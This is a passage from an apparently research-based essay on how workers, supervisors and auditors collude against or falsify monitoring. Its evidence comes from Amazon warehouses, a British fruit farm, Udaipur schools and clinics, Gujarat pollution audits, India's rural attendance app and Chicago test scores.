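The arrangement meets the theoretical conditions for collusion on a very small scale. The two could speak to each other, each could see whether the other had kept the promise, and a friend who failed to turn up could expect no help the next day. The favour took little effort and was valuable to the friend who received it. The arrangement also required neighbouring stations. The stower mentioned working beside his friend "one day", which suggests that they didn't always work side by side, and a manager who separated them could end the arrangement without knowing that it existed.

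Such an exchange would be harder to extend to a larger group. One neighbour can hide one person's absence, but if everybody took a break at once, nobody would be left to scan. The exchange therefore gives two friends some freedom without giving the workforce any power over the pace of work.

### Why there was so little collective action

Beyond such favours, Cheon and Erickson found little evidence of collective action. Workers read and posted tips online, as app drivers do on their forums, but mostly used them alone. Cheon and Erickson suggest two possible reasons, individual scoring and Amazon's obstruction of unions and strikes. The isolated work also left workers few chances to talk.

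Individual scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Roy's and Burawoy's operators had individual piece rates and still kept a common ceiling. Their employers also knew less about the pace of work than Amazon does. The price engineers timed jobs only on occasional visits, and between visits they depended on what the operators turned in. Amazon's scanners time the workers who shelve, pick and pack goods throughout the shift. For a slow-down to hide what is possible, workers in many buildings who have never met would have to join it, because otherwise the company could compare one site with another. This is an inference from how the systems differ, and no study has tested it, but it would explain why a group in one warehouse might see no point in a norm like Hawthorne's.

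However, scanners and isolation together don't always prevent workers from slowing down together. Cheon and Erickson contrast their results with Craig Gent's doctoral thesis *The Politics of Algorithmic Management* (2018), which includes research at a food distribution centre where workers also had little opportunity to talk. A small group there still developed what Gent calls "collective guile", a shared understanding of their situation that let them coordinate slow-downs. This resembles tacit collusion, since people who know the same routine may be able to tell what others are doing from their pace.

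Management may explain part of the difference. Gent found that managers had withdrawn from the shop floor and left decisions to the software. Managers in Amazon's warehouses both walked the floor and watched the figures, which Cheon and Erickson call "double monitoring". A manager who is present can notice that several people have slowed down together, while software that scores each person separately may record only a low rate for each of them. But the workplaces differed in many other ways, so the comparison can only suggest this explanation.

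The Amazon study was also unlikely to detect organised groups. Its 16 interviewees worked at 16 different sites, so no two could have described the same slow-down, and none could confirm or correct another's account. In the Bank Wiring study, by contrast, one observer watched a single group for half a year. Members of an organised group would also have had good reason to avoid public forums and interviews with strangers. Cheon and Erickson expect that workers kept some tricks secret because Amazon could have blocked them. The interviewees had volunteered from online communities, where people who rely on forums rather than colleagues are probably overrepresented. The study is therefore good evidence that individual tricks were common among these workers, but much weaker evidence that collective ones were rare at Amazon.

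### Managers who can change the record

The group chief at Hawthorne decided whether to accept a claim for lost time, and Amazon's managers make a similar decision about logged idle periods. Cheon and Erickson call the manager a "context prober" because he or she checks whether an unusual figure has an innocent cause. In their account, this makes managers the main source of unpredictability in the warehouse. Ride-hailing drivers complain of an inflexible algorithm, but warehouse workers worried more about which manager would read the figures.

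Workers therefore benefited from good relations with their managers. The system once recorded an hour of one worker's time as a break, and the manager accepted the worker's word that this was wrong. The worker credited their decent relationship and said that others could run into problems. Another interviewee described managers who used the tracking to give someone a hard time. Workers whose jobs involved no scanning depended on managers even more, since they had no software to trick.

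The conditions that Tirole thought dangerous are present here: a supervisor with discretion, a lasting relationship, and a worker with something to lose. But these accounts don't by themselves show vertical collusion, because a manager who corrects a false record makes the measurement more accurate, and no interviewee described paying for leniency. An employer could remove the discretion, as Tirole's firm does when it forbids foremen to excuse absences, but Amazon would then be punishing workers when conveyor belts stall or scanners log them out.

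Managers also have their own figures to protect. Amazon calculates a team's rate by dividing its total volume by its total hours, and one worker said some managers improved this figure by hiding hours. If a team handles 10,000 items in 100 hours, its rate is 100 an hour. Removing five hours from the calculation raises the rate to about 105, although nobody has worked faster. If a manager does this alone, it is metric gaming. It becomes collusion if the workers whose hours disappear know about it and gain something in return, such as an idle period that no longer counts against them. The interview doesn't establish which happened, or how often. Amazon's edit logs might, but Cheon and Erickson chose not to seek the company's cooperation because it would have restricted what they could publish.

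### Who gains from the tricks

Cheon and Erickson apply Burawoy's argument to most of what they found. They use the term "active consenting-resistance" for workers who use a trick to keep up their rate, because these workers resist the software while accepting its goal. Sitting on a case of water behind a station while keeping up the rate is a more passive form, because it breaks a rule without exploiting the software. They count giving a false location or hiding in the toilets as refusing to play the game at all. They think Amazon is unlikely to act against the most common tricks, because these keep productivity high.

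The argument fits some tricks much better than others. Amazon gains when a stower shelves ten books in one movement, but not when a picker passes a slow route to someone else, and the second picker loses. Amazon also punishes some evasions severely. It immediately fired friends of one interviewee after catching them in the break room while they were clocked in.

Employers can also lose by watching too closely. The machine shop's rules about tools slowed the work they were supposed to control, and a later factory experiment by Ethan Bernstein tested whether giving workers more privacy would raise output. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees similarly complained that the computer sent them back and forth across the warehouse, and some of what they hid was a better way to work.

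Even informal organisation behind managers' backs may help the employer. Casas Gonzalez (2025) studied a medium-sized electronics manufacturer in Germany between 2017 and 2019, where workers faced targets they couldn't realistically meet. Under Burawoy's theory, a game stops engaging workers when its outcome becomes too uncertain, so these workers would be expected to give up. Instead they tried very hard, improvised solutions and organised themselves outside their superiors' orders. They had the cooperation and independence from management that a slow-down requires, but used both to get closer to the company's targets.

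## Experiments with monitored workers and auditors

Some of the groups studied in factories and warehouses held their output down and others pushed it up, but the workplaces differed in too many ways to show why. Experiments can come closer to identifying a cause by changing how people are paid or watched and comparing the result with a group or period in which nothing changed. Most of the experiments relevant to collusion were designed to test a pay scheme or a form of monitoring, so they show what people did more clearly than what they said to each other.

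### Fruit pickers who held back

In the summer of 2002, a large British fruit farm changed its pay scheme halfway through the season. In *Relative and Absolute Incentives*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2004) used the farm's records to follow 142 pickers over 108 days, with half of those days before the change and half after. Each picker had a bar code, so the records showed how much fruit each one picked in each field each day.

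At first, pay depended on how a picker compared with the others in the same field. The farm set an average hourly wage in advance and divided it by the group's average output to get a rate per kilogram. A picker's pay was therefore

hourly pay = average wage × (own output ÷ group's average output).

Suppose ten people work in a field and the average wage is £5 an hour. These figures are invented, but the rule is the one the farm used.

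| Kilograms picked per hour | Rate per kilogram | Hourly pay of the first picker | Hourly pay of each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten pick 10 | 50p | £5.00 | £5.00 |
| The first picks 12, the others 10 | 49p | £5.88 | £4.90 |
| All ten pick 12 | 42p | £5.00 | £5.00 |
| All ten pick 7 | 71p | £5.00 | £5.00 |

The fast picker's extra 88p comes entirely from the other nine, who lose about 10p each. Economists call such a side effect on others an externality. Everyone still earns £5 if they all speed up or all slow down, so slowing down together gets them the same pay for less work. The farm topped up anyone who fell below the minimum wage and made clear it would dismiss people who repeatedly needed the top-up. That put pressure on a picker who was slower than the rest, but not on a group that slowed down together.

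For the second half of the season, the farm paid a fixed piece rate, set in advance. For example, at 50p per kilogram, someone who picks 12 kilograms earns £6 and does not lower the others' pay. The average picker's productivity was at least 50% higher under this scheme, with no loss of quality. The farm had not announced the change beforehand, and it kept the same tasks, managers and workforce.

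The farm originally chose relative pay because weather and field conditions affect everyone's output. But once all the pickers slowed down, the farm could not tell from the comparison whether they were making less effort or the field was bad, as theory predicts.

Self-interest alone doesn't explain such a large change. Under relative pay, a picker who works faster also slightly lowers the rate for his or her own fruit. In the researchers' model, this reduces the effort of selfish, identical pickers to √(1 − 1/N) times its level under piece rates, where N is the size of the group. With ten pickers, the reduction is only about 5%, and shrinks as the group grows. But the pickers didn't cooperate fully either. The group's total hourly pay was fixed, so a fully cooperative group would have worked as little as the farm would tolerate.

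The pickers' actual behaviour lay in between, as if each gave some weight to the others' pay. If π is the weight on a colleague's pay relative to one's own, the same model implies that in a large group, relative pay reduces effort to √(1 − π) times its piece-rate level. A 50% increase after the change means earlier effort was two-thirds of later effort, so π is about 0.56. Bandiera and colleagues similarly estimate that the average picker weighted their own benefit about twice as heavily as the others'.

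### Friends, and bushes too tall to see over

The researchers also asked the pickers who their friends on the farm were. Because the groups changed daily, the researchers could compare the same person's output on days with many friends nearby and days with few. Under relative pay, people picked less when friends made up more of the group, especially if the group was small. Under piece rates, friends made no difference. If chatting alone had slowed friends down, it should have done so under both schemes.

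This restraint has two likely explanations. Pickers may have been altruistic and disliked costing their friends money, or they may have colluded tacitly to keep everyone's output down. The 2004 draft did not distinguish between them, because both predict the same behaviour in an open field.

The version published in 2005, *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, also covered a second kind of fruit, which grew on bushes so tall and dense that pickers could not see how fast their neighbours were working. Changing the pay scheme did not affect productivity there, which indicated that pickers had held back only where they could see each other.

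Pure altruists would have held back to protect their colleagues' pay in both kinds of field, but workers who hold back to avoid others' anger, or to keep others holding back too, have no reason to do so when nobody can see them. The result therefore supports the view that workers must be able to observe each other to collude. It also makes other explanations for the 50% increase less likely, because practice or better weather in the second half of the season should have made people pick the second fruit faster too.

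However, the farm did not assign the pay schemes at random, and everyone experienced them in the same order. The two kinds of fruit may also have differed in ways other than visibility. The records don't show whether or how the pickers enforced their restraint. They lived on the farm, so a fast picker would have seen the others after work, but nobody recorded a threat or a quarrel. The pickers held back even though they knew their work permits lasted six months at most, which contradicts the simplest theory.

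### Curtains around a production line

The pickers' restraint depended on whether they could see one another. Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) instead examined what happens when managers can't see the workers. He studied a mobile-phone factory in southern China where managers could watch every line across an open floor.

Bernstein first arranged for three students to take jobs on the lines without telling the other workers that they were doing research. Their colleagues taught them quicker methods than the official ones, and taught them to return to the official ones when a manager approached. The workers were hiding better ways to do the job, not idleness, because they thought that explaining these methods to a manager would cause more trouble than it was worth.

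Bernstein had curtains put up around four randomly chosen production lines out of 32. Over the following months, the curtained lines produced roughly 10% to 15% more defect-free units an hour than they would have without the curtains, judging by the other lines. Observers inside the curtains reported that workers experimented more openly, swapped tasks and solved problems together.

The curtains hid these workers from managers but not from each other. Machine operators in Roy's factory had used much the same privacy to restrict output, but this group used it to produce more. A supervisor who discovers that workers are hiding something therefore can't assume that it is misconduct, and one who punishes every departure from the official method will also suppress improvements.

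The experiment is less informative about cases in which workers hide results, because the curtains concealed only how people worked. The factory still counted finished and faulty units. Four lines are also a small sample, and the attention may have encouraged the workers, though that effect would probably have faded over several months.

### Cameras in village schools

The pickers and phone assemblers cooperated with people doing the same work. Two attendance experiments in Udaipur, a district in Rajasthan, India, show that a person with power over the record can make a difference. Seva Mandir, a local charity, monitored attendance in both.

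In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) studied village schools run by the charity Seva Mandir. Each school had one teacher and closed when that teacher was absent, which was 44% of the time before the experiment. In September 2003, the charity gave cameras to teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher with the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped the date and time on each picture. A day counted only if the two photographs were taken at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. India's attendance app for public works later used dated photographs in a similar way.

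Pay followed automatically from the number of days. A teacher received 500 rupees for up to ten days in a month and 50 rupees for each further day, and so earned 1,000 rupees for 20 days and 1,200 for 24. Teachers in 56 comparison schools received 1,000 rupees a month however often they came. Seva Mandir reminded them that it could dismiss them for repeated absence, but dismissed nobody during the study.

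The researchers measured attendance separately, through unannounced visits. Over 30 months, teachers with cameras were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% in the other schools. After a year, pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher in the camera schools. After four years, attendance in those schools was still higher, at 72% compared with 61%.

The visits also let the researchers check for cheating. They had both photographs and a visit for 1,337 school days, and the two agreed in 80% of cases. In 4% of cases, the teacher had photographs for a full day but was away when the visitor came in the middle of it. In 13%, the visitor found the school open but the photographs did not qualify, often because they were less than five hours apart. When the two disagreed, teachers therefore lost credit for a day more often than they gained it.

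The money seems to have affected attendance separately from the monitoring. A teacher who has been ill and worked only five days by the 20th of the month can hardly get past ten, so working the remaining days brings no extra pay. The count restarts on the first of the next month. Teachers who had fallen short in this way came to work more often as soon as the new month began, while those who had already passed ten days showed no such increase. The camera recorded both groups in the same way, so monitoring alone would not produce this pattern.

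The scheme left few openings for vertical collusion. To create a false record, a teacher had to be in one place with eight children and a camera on two occasions, and no local supervisor decided which absences to forgive. Seva Mandir credited teachers for days when a camera was broken, but they had to report the fault within 48 hours, and someone came to replace the camera.

### Time stamps for nurses

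Encouraged by the results in its schools, Seva Mandir agreed with the government to monitor nurses at small rural health centres. A survey in 2002 and 2003 had found that these centres were closed 56% of the time, usually because the nurse was absent. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes what followed.

Each nurse had to sign a register three times a day and stamp it with a password-protected machine that printed the date and time. In the larger part of the experiment, Seva Mandir monitored nurses on Mondays at 33 randomly chosen single-nurse centres, with 39 similar centres for comparison. In the other part, it monitored the second nurse three days a week at 16 two-nurse centres, with 12 more for comparison. The district's chief medical officer announced that nurses absent for more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for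 each absence, and would be suspended if this happened again in another month.

Seva Mandir, which did not pay the nurses, collected the registers, counted the absences and sent the figures to the government health centre in charge of each nurse. Officials there decided whether to accept a nurse's reasons for missing a day and made the deductions from her salary. If they accepted that she had been at a meeting or on an immunisation round, the day became an "exempt day" and counted as attendance.

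One exemption could save a nurse three days' pay. If she misses three of the four monitored Mondays in a month, she has been absent 75% of the time and loses that amount. If the official exempts one of those absences, her rate falls to 50% and she loses nothing, because the penalty applies only to nurses absent more than half the time.

The scheme worked very well at first. During unannounced visits to the one-nurse centres on Mondays between May and October 2006, 59% of the monitored nurses were present, compared with 30% of the others. But from November to the following June, attendance was 43% in both groups. By July 2007, it had fallen to about 25% among the monitored nurses, lower than the roughly 35% among the others. Attendance at the two-nurse centres also improved at first and then fell back.

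| | Teachers | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The charity | The government |
| Attendance record | Two dated photographs a day | Three time stamps a day |
| Who decided on excuses | The charity, under fixed rules | Local health officials |
| Who applied the pay rule | The charity | Local health officials |
| Early result | Attendance improved at once | Attendance on monitored days roughly doubled at one-nurse centres |
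| Later result | Still better after four years | No improvement left after about 16 months |

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the local health administration deliberately undermined the scheme by letting nurses claim more and more exempt days. Some claims may have been genuine, but the district had ordered all nurses to be at their centres on Mondays and ruled out meetings and field visits that day, so officials had little reason to exempt many Mondays.

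If the officials knew that the excuses were false, this was vertical collusion between nurses and intermediaries. It is less clear what the officials gained, since the study doesn't report any payments or favours in return. They may have wanted to avoid quarrels with people they had to work with, as the foremen do in Tirole's theory, or they may have disliked an outside charity's scheme. The machines seem to have worked throughout. The scheme failed at the next step, where somebody had to decide which days without stamps counted as absences.

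J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by the research network behind the experiment, concludes that such incentives quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over applying them. This goes further than the evidence, because both experiments compared monitoring with no monitoring and neither varied who could grant exemptions. The teachers also worked on short contracts, with many people waiting for their jobs, for a charity that wanted the scheme to succeed, whereas most of the monitored nurses had secure government posts. A strict rule might have failed with the nurses too, since the same officials could have neglected to make the deductions. Removing all discretion would also have penalised nurses who were out vaccinating children.

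Even when the nurses' attendance improved, patient numbers did not rise. J-PAL reports that visitors found fewer than one patient at a centre on average, compared with two or three a couple of years earlier. People may have needed longer to trust that a nurse would be there, or may have preferred other healers. The public therefore lost fewer consultations to the nurses' later absence than the attendance figures suggest, but the government still paid for care that was often unavailable.

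### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

The Udaipur researchers could only infer vertical collusion from the exemptions and the falling attendance. A larger experiment in the state of Gujarat measured false reports directly and changed the incentives of the people who wrote them. Its subjects were industrial plants and outside audit firms, which supervised the plants for the state's pollution regulator much as managers supervise employees.

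Under the usual system, the plant chose the auditor and paid for the audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors evidently did not take all the required measurements.

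The system already had safeguards against this. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, a team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. The three-year limit should have made favours harder to exchange, but each plant chose its next auditor, so a firm known for being lenient could expect new customers when its old ones had to leave.

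The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways during 2009 and 2010:

- A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a few weeks.
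- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the usual system. The auditors there did not know they could be re-checked, so the results show how they normally behaved. For 29% of readings, they reported a value below the legal limit when the re-check suggested it was above. The new arrangements cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

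Auditors under the usual system reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but re-checks found 59% above it. The auditors also placed 73% of readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where the re-checks found only 19%. The figures they chose were high enough to look plausible and low enough to avoid attention.

Some of these invented figures hurt plants by making them look dirtier than they were. The re-checks found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors probably invented ordinary readings because that cost less than measuring excellent ones, so the false reports came partly from auditors saving themselves work and only partly from favours to the client. The low price of audits fits both explanations, because a plant that wants a particular result has no reason to pay for real measurements.

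### Why the same auditors became more honest

Several auditing firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules. Their skills and character were the same in both groups of plants, so although the new system might have attracted more honest auditors, that isn't the main explanation.

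The experiment introduced the first three changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Each probably depended on the others. Higher pay without re-checks would have left auditors free to take side payments as well, and re-checks alone would have left them dependent on plants for their next job. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the start of the bonus was not randomized, so another change at the new year could have contributed to the jump.

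The bonus was vulnerable to the kind of collusion seen among the fruit pickers. It ranked auditors against each other, so if all of them had skewed their readings by the same amount, none would have lost their place. The results show no sign of such an agreement. The auditors worked at different plants and couldn't easily see one another's readings, and one who secretly reported the truth would have moved up the ranking.

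More honest reports also led to cleaner plants. About six months after the last audits, independent measurements showed emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

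The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few comparison plants with extremely high readings account for part of the reduction, and when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) also tested whether more frequent inspections would help. In its preliminary results, additional visits by the regulator's teams raised inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 per plant a year. The extra inspections mostly led to letters: official notices of violations more than doubled, but costly penalties did not increase significantly. Pollution did not fall by a statistically clear amount. The best estimate was a fall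 of 0.1 standard deviations, about half the effect of the audit reform.

The audit reform also relied on the colleges that did the re-checks to be honest. Duflo and colleagues argue that this is a reason to re-check fairly often, rather than rarely with enormous penalties. When there are few re-checks, each one determines more of an auditor's pay, and there are fewer people to bribe. In Gujarat, the colleges were licensed to audit a different class of plants, so the colleges would never compete for these audits or depend on these plants for work. The study did not re-check the colleges.

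## Official records of falsified attendance and test scores

The re-checks in Gujarat exposed false pollution readings by repeating the measurements at the plants. Most administrations can't afford to repeat so many measurements, so they have to look for falsification in the records they already hold. Officials in India did this with photographs of rural labourers, and two economists did it with answer sheets from Chicago's schools. In both cases, people who could gain by altering the records had handled them.

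### Two photographs a day

A 2005 law gave India's rural households a right to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Attendance used to go into a paper register that both workers and supervisors could check. In 2021 the government launched an attendance app, the National Mobile Monitoring System. A worksite supervisor, called a "mate", photographs the workers at the start and end of the day, and the app adds the time and location to each picture. Informatics' *Appscape October 2025* (2025), a government publication, presents these photographs as a safeguard against recording attendance for people who aren't there.

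The Ministry of Rural Development made the app mandatory in May 2022, and from January 2023 the rule covered all works except those for individual beneficiaries. *Discrepancies in NMMS App* (2025), the ministry's answer to a question in parliament, reports that 95.59% of attendance was recorded through the app in the financial year up to 25 July 2025.

Dated photographs had worked well in Udaipur's village schools, but the Indian app accepted almost any image. In 2024 the news site BOOM reported that a workers' union in Rajasthan had found a picture of the same green bush on several attendance sheets. The time stamps were minutes apart, and somebody had uploaded the pictures at almost the same time, about four hours later. The union also found photos of cows, ceilings, and the same five people at different worksites.

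### The directive of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 the ministry told the states that misuse had undermined the credibility of the system. Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* lists the irregularities in the ministry's letter:

- irrelevant photographs;
- photographs of older photographs instead of live pictures;
- a different number of workers in the record than at the site;
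- inconsistent entries for workers' gender;
- the same photograph on several attendance sheets;
- morning and afternoon photographs that did not match;
- missing afternoon photographs.

To address this, the ministry had people check the photographs. Village councils had to verify every one, and officials at the block, district and state levels above them had to re-check 20%, 10% and 5% respectively. A worker with only one photograph would get half a day's pay, and a worker with none would get nothing.

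These checks would be a strong deterrent if officials could recognize false photographs and had time to review their full samples. Suppose a village council lets a false photograph through, and each higher level picks its sample at random. The chance that none of the three levels looks at it is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 68%. For five false photographs, the chance that nobody above the village looks at any of them falls to about 15%. But an official who looks at a picture of five real people can't tell that they also appear at another site. The ministry also provided no extra staff. Chakradhar Buddha of LibTech India, a research and advocacy group, pointed out in The Wire that some areas produce thousands of photographs a day in summer.

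### Who had to cooperate

A mate can upload a false photograph alone, but profiting from it usually requires others. Village and block officials must accept the entry. The wage goes straight to the listed worker's bank or post office account, so either that worker must share the money or someone else must control the account. If the mate and the worker split a wage for a day that nobody worked, they collude vertically, and an official who takes a share for approving it joins the collusion.

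An official who never looks at the photographs leaves the same record as one who takes a bribe. A union activist told BOOM that whoever uploaded and monitored the pictures was "obviously" part of a corrupt hierarchy, but the activist was inferring this from the images. Later disciplinary cases are somewhat better evidence. In November 2026, Amar Ujala's *संतकबीरनगर* (2026) reported that 24 people in one district of Uttar Pradesh would lose their posts over irregular attendance, and that the authorities would also strike off mates who had uploaded forged records.

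Workers can also be the victims. In Gambhirpur, a village in Bihar, officials had promised residents work digging a field, but an excavator did the job the night before. The residents told BOOM that officials photographed them at the site for the app and that none of them were paid.

### When the connection fails

The main danger for honest workers was that the app would fail to record a day they had worked. Mates could take photographs offline, but they needed a connection to upload them. Buddha objected that the scheme had always paid for completed tasks, while the new rule could halve the wage of someone who had finished the whole task. Few workers could check whether their photographs had arrived, since many had no smartphone. He reported that officials in the Nallamala forest had stopped offering work because they feared being blamed for wages that workers lost because of the app.

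Some of the irregularities on the ministry's list may therefore have been errors. A missing afternoon photograph can mean that nobody was working, that the signal failed, or that the workers had finished and gone home. The half-pay rule also gives a mate with a bad connection a reason to upload an old picture, so that people who worked get their full wage.

The ministry told parliament on 29 July that it knew of no lost work or wages, citing the offline mode and exemptions that block officials could grant. It had received 95 complaints about the app, 47 of them from Bihar. It also said there were no reported discrepancies between the app and the paper registers, three weeks after its own letter about misuse. The letter and this claim could both be true, because if the same people fill in the app and the register, they can put the same false names in both. Mainstream Weekly's *NREGA Sangharsh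 Morcha demands NMMS App be revoked, social audits be strengthened* (2025) carried a call from a coalition of workers' groups for more social audits, in which local people compare official records with what happened.

### A new scheme and a cloned app

A new law replaced the scheme on 1 July 2026, raising the guarantee from 100 to 125 days and keeping the app. According to Prokerala's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026), the programme had almost 109 million active workers and about two million active worksites by late October, and the government described the transition as seamless.

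By then the ministry had already found large-scale fraud. In August, during a video conference with Rajasthan's government, it learned of about 256,000 duplicated photographs in the face checks used to confirm workers' attendance in the state. About 205,000 of them, or 80%, came from one district, Jaisalmer. webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026) reports that five teams then visited the area and found neither workers nor any sign of work in most places. The official in charge suspected that somebody had built a copy of the app to get around its controls. The official app was supposed to accept attendance only within 50 metres of the site, but there were reports of people marking it from elsewhere. The investigation was still under way.

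This was probably not the first such copy. A year earlier, officials in Jammu and Kashmir had reported a fake version of the app to the police, according to Kashmir Images' *RDD sounds alarm on fake NMMS MGNREGA App, FIR lodged* (2025). Hindustan Times' *UP Congress chief slams BJP over VB G RAM G ‘attendance fraud’* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the opposition Congress party alleged forged attendance in nine districts of Uttar Pradesh. The party was attacking the government, so its count needs independent confirmation.

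On 23 October the ministry launched a new version of the app, developed with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. According to the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia (2026), it verifies faces with AI, tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, and runs security checks on the phone. The government will release wages only after the photographs are checked for duplicates and the finished work is measured electronically. At the end of November, Jagran's *VB G-Ram G में फर्जीवाड़े का नया तरीका!* (2026) reported that Rampur district had increased its monitoring although it had no known cases. It is too early to tell whether the new version works.

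### Answer sheets in Chicago

India's officials counted suspicious records but did not estimate how much falsification there was in total. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt tried to estimate this for Chicago's public schools. They had the answers of every pupil in grades 3 to 8 on a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics between 1993 and 2000. After the test, school staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave them a chance to change answers. Jacob and Levitt use "teacher cheating" to mean anything a teacher or administrator did to falsify the results.

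They looked for two signs. One was a class whose scores jumped in one year and fell back the next, because pupils don't keep knowledge they never had. For each class they ranked the average gain in both years against other classes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and computed

score = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

A class with a gain at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th next year scores 0.95² + (1 − 0.10)², or about 1.71. If the same class makes an average gain next year, it scores only about 1.15. The second score is lower because a good teacher's pupils should keep much of what they learned.

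The other sign was an odd pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt combined four measures:

- how unlikely the longest or strangest block of identical answers was, given the pupils' backgrounds and their other test scores;
- how similar the pupils' answers were across the whole test;
- whether that similarity was much greater on some questions than on others;
- whether pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with others who had the same total score.

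Suspicious answers and a jump and fall in scores can each occur by chance. In most classrooms the two were almost unrelated, but among those with the most suspicious answers, the share with a jump and fall in scores rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating. As a made-up example, suppose 50 of 1,000 classes have very suspicious answers. If score jumps were about as common there as elsewhere, three of the 50 would have one. If 14 do, the excess is 11 classes, or 1.1% of the total. This calculation estimates how many classes had cheating without identifying which 11 of the 14 they were.

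In the real data, the excess was between 1.1% and 2.1% of classes for a single test, depending on the cut-off for a suspicious result. Pupils took four tests a year, and between 3.4% and 5.6% of classes appeared to have cheated on at least one. Jacob and Levitt summarise this as at least 4% to 5% of classrooms a year. The estimate assumes that the two signs are as weakly related in the most unusual honest classrooms as in ordinary ones, which the data can't confirm directly.

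### Testing the suspects again

In spring 2002 the school authorities let Jacob and Levitt check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented cheating. Jacob and Levitt chose the classrooms beforehand and described the retest in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). The table gives average gains since the previous spring, in test points.

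| Classrooms | Gain on the official reading test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Classes with both signs lost more than half their gain, while those with large gains and ordinary answers kept theirs. The second group in the table may have had weak teachers who cheated to hide how little their pupils had learned. Because of the results, the authorities began disciplinary action against some teachers, principals and other staff.

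A retest is needed before punishing anyone, because even a method that rarely flags honest teachers can produce a list that includes many of them. In Jacob and Levitt's simulations, the method flagged about 2% of teachers who had honestly raised scores by six questions for half the class, and just over half of those who had produced the same gain by crude cheating. If one in ten classes with such gains had cheated, about a quarter of the flagged teachers would be innocent.

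### When the scores began to matter

The test had few consequences before 1996. The city then put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading. If a school on probation failed to improve, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign its staff. The city also began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored too low.

In classes one standard deviation below average, the two policies raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by about 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points, respectively. The average rate was 1.1%, so the increase was large for a weak class subject to both policies. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. The authorities did not close any elementary school on probation during the period, so the threat of closure alone seems to have been enough to increase cheating.

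Teachers probably also cheated less when cheating was harder. Mixed-grade classes, where a cheat would need two sets of correct answers, were about 65% less likely to look suspicious. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were roughly 50% more likely to look suspicious. But these teachers and classes may have differed in other ways, and only third-grade teachers were allowed to test their own pupils.

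### What the patterns miss

In both countries, much of the falsification could be detected only by comparing many records. A photograph of a bush is obviously false, but one of five labourers seems genuine until the same five appear elsewhere. Similarly, one pupil's answer sheet seems ordinary until twenty others contain the same unusual run of answers. Careful falsifiers can avoid such patterns. When Jacob and Levitt altered six answers for half of a class in a computer simulation, their method caught just under 60% of cases if the answers formed a block, but only 34% if they were scattered. It caught almost none of the smallest changes. They also left out a common practice, filling in blank answers at the end of a test with the same letter, because a teacher could say that the pupils had been told to guess that way.

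The photographs from Gambhirpur might pass even India's new checks. They showed real people at the right place, and a measurement would confirm that somebody had dug the field. Only the residents could report that a machine had done it and that they had received nothing. Searching for duplicates also becomes less useful once people know about it, because a mate can gather villagers for a new picture, so a fall in duplicates would not prove that attendance records had become more accurate.

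The patterns also don't reliably show whether people acted together. A Chicago teacher could falsify scores alone, because teachers sometimes handled the answer sheets for tests that measured their own work. But suspicious classes clustered in the same schools. A class was about 1.6 percentage points more likely to be suspicious if the share of other classes in its school that were suspicious was ten points higher. Jacob and Levitt see this as a possible sign that a principal, counsellor or test coordinator was altering the sheets centrally. Teachers under the same pressure could also have separately decided to falsify scores. The fare data on drivers' log-offs are ambiguous in the same way.

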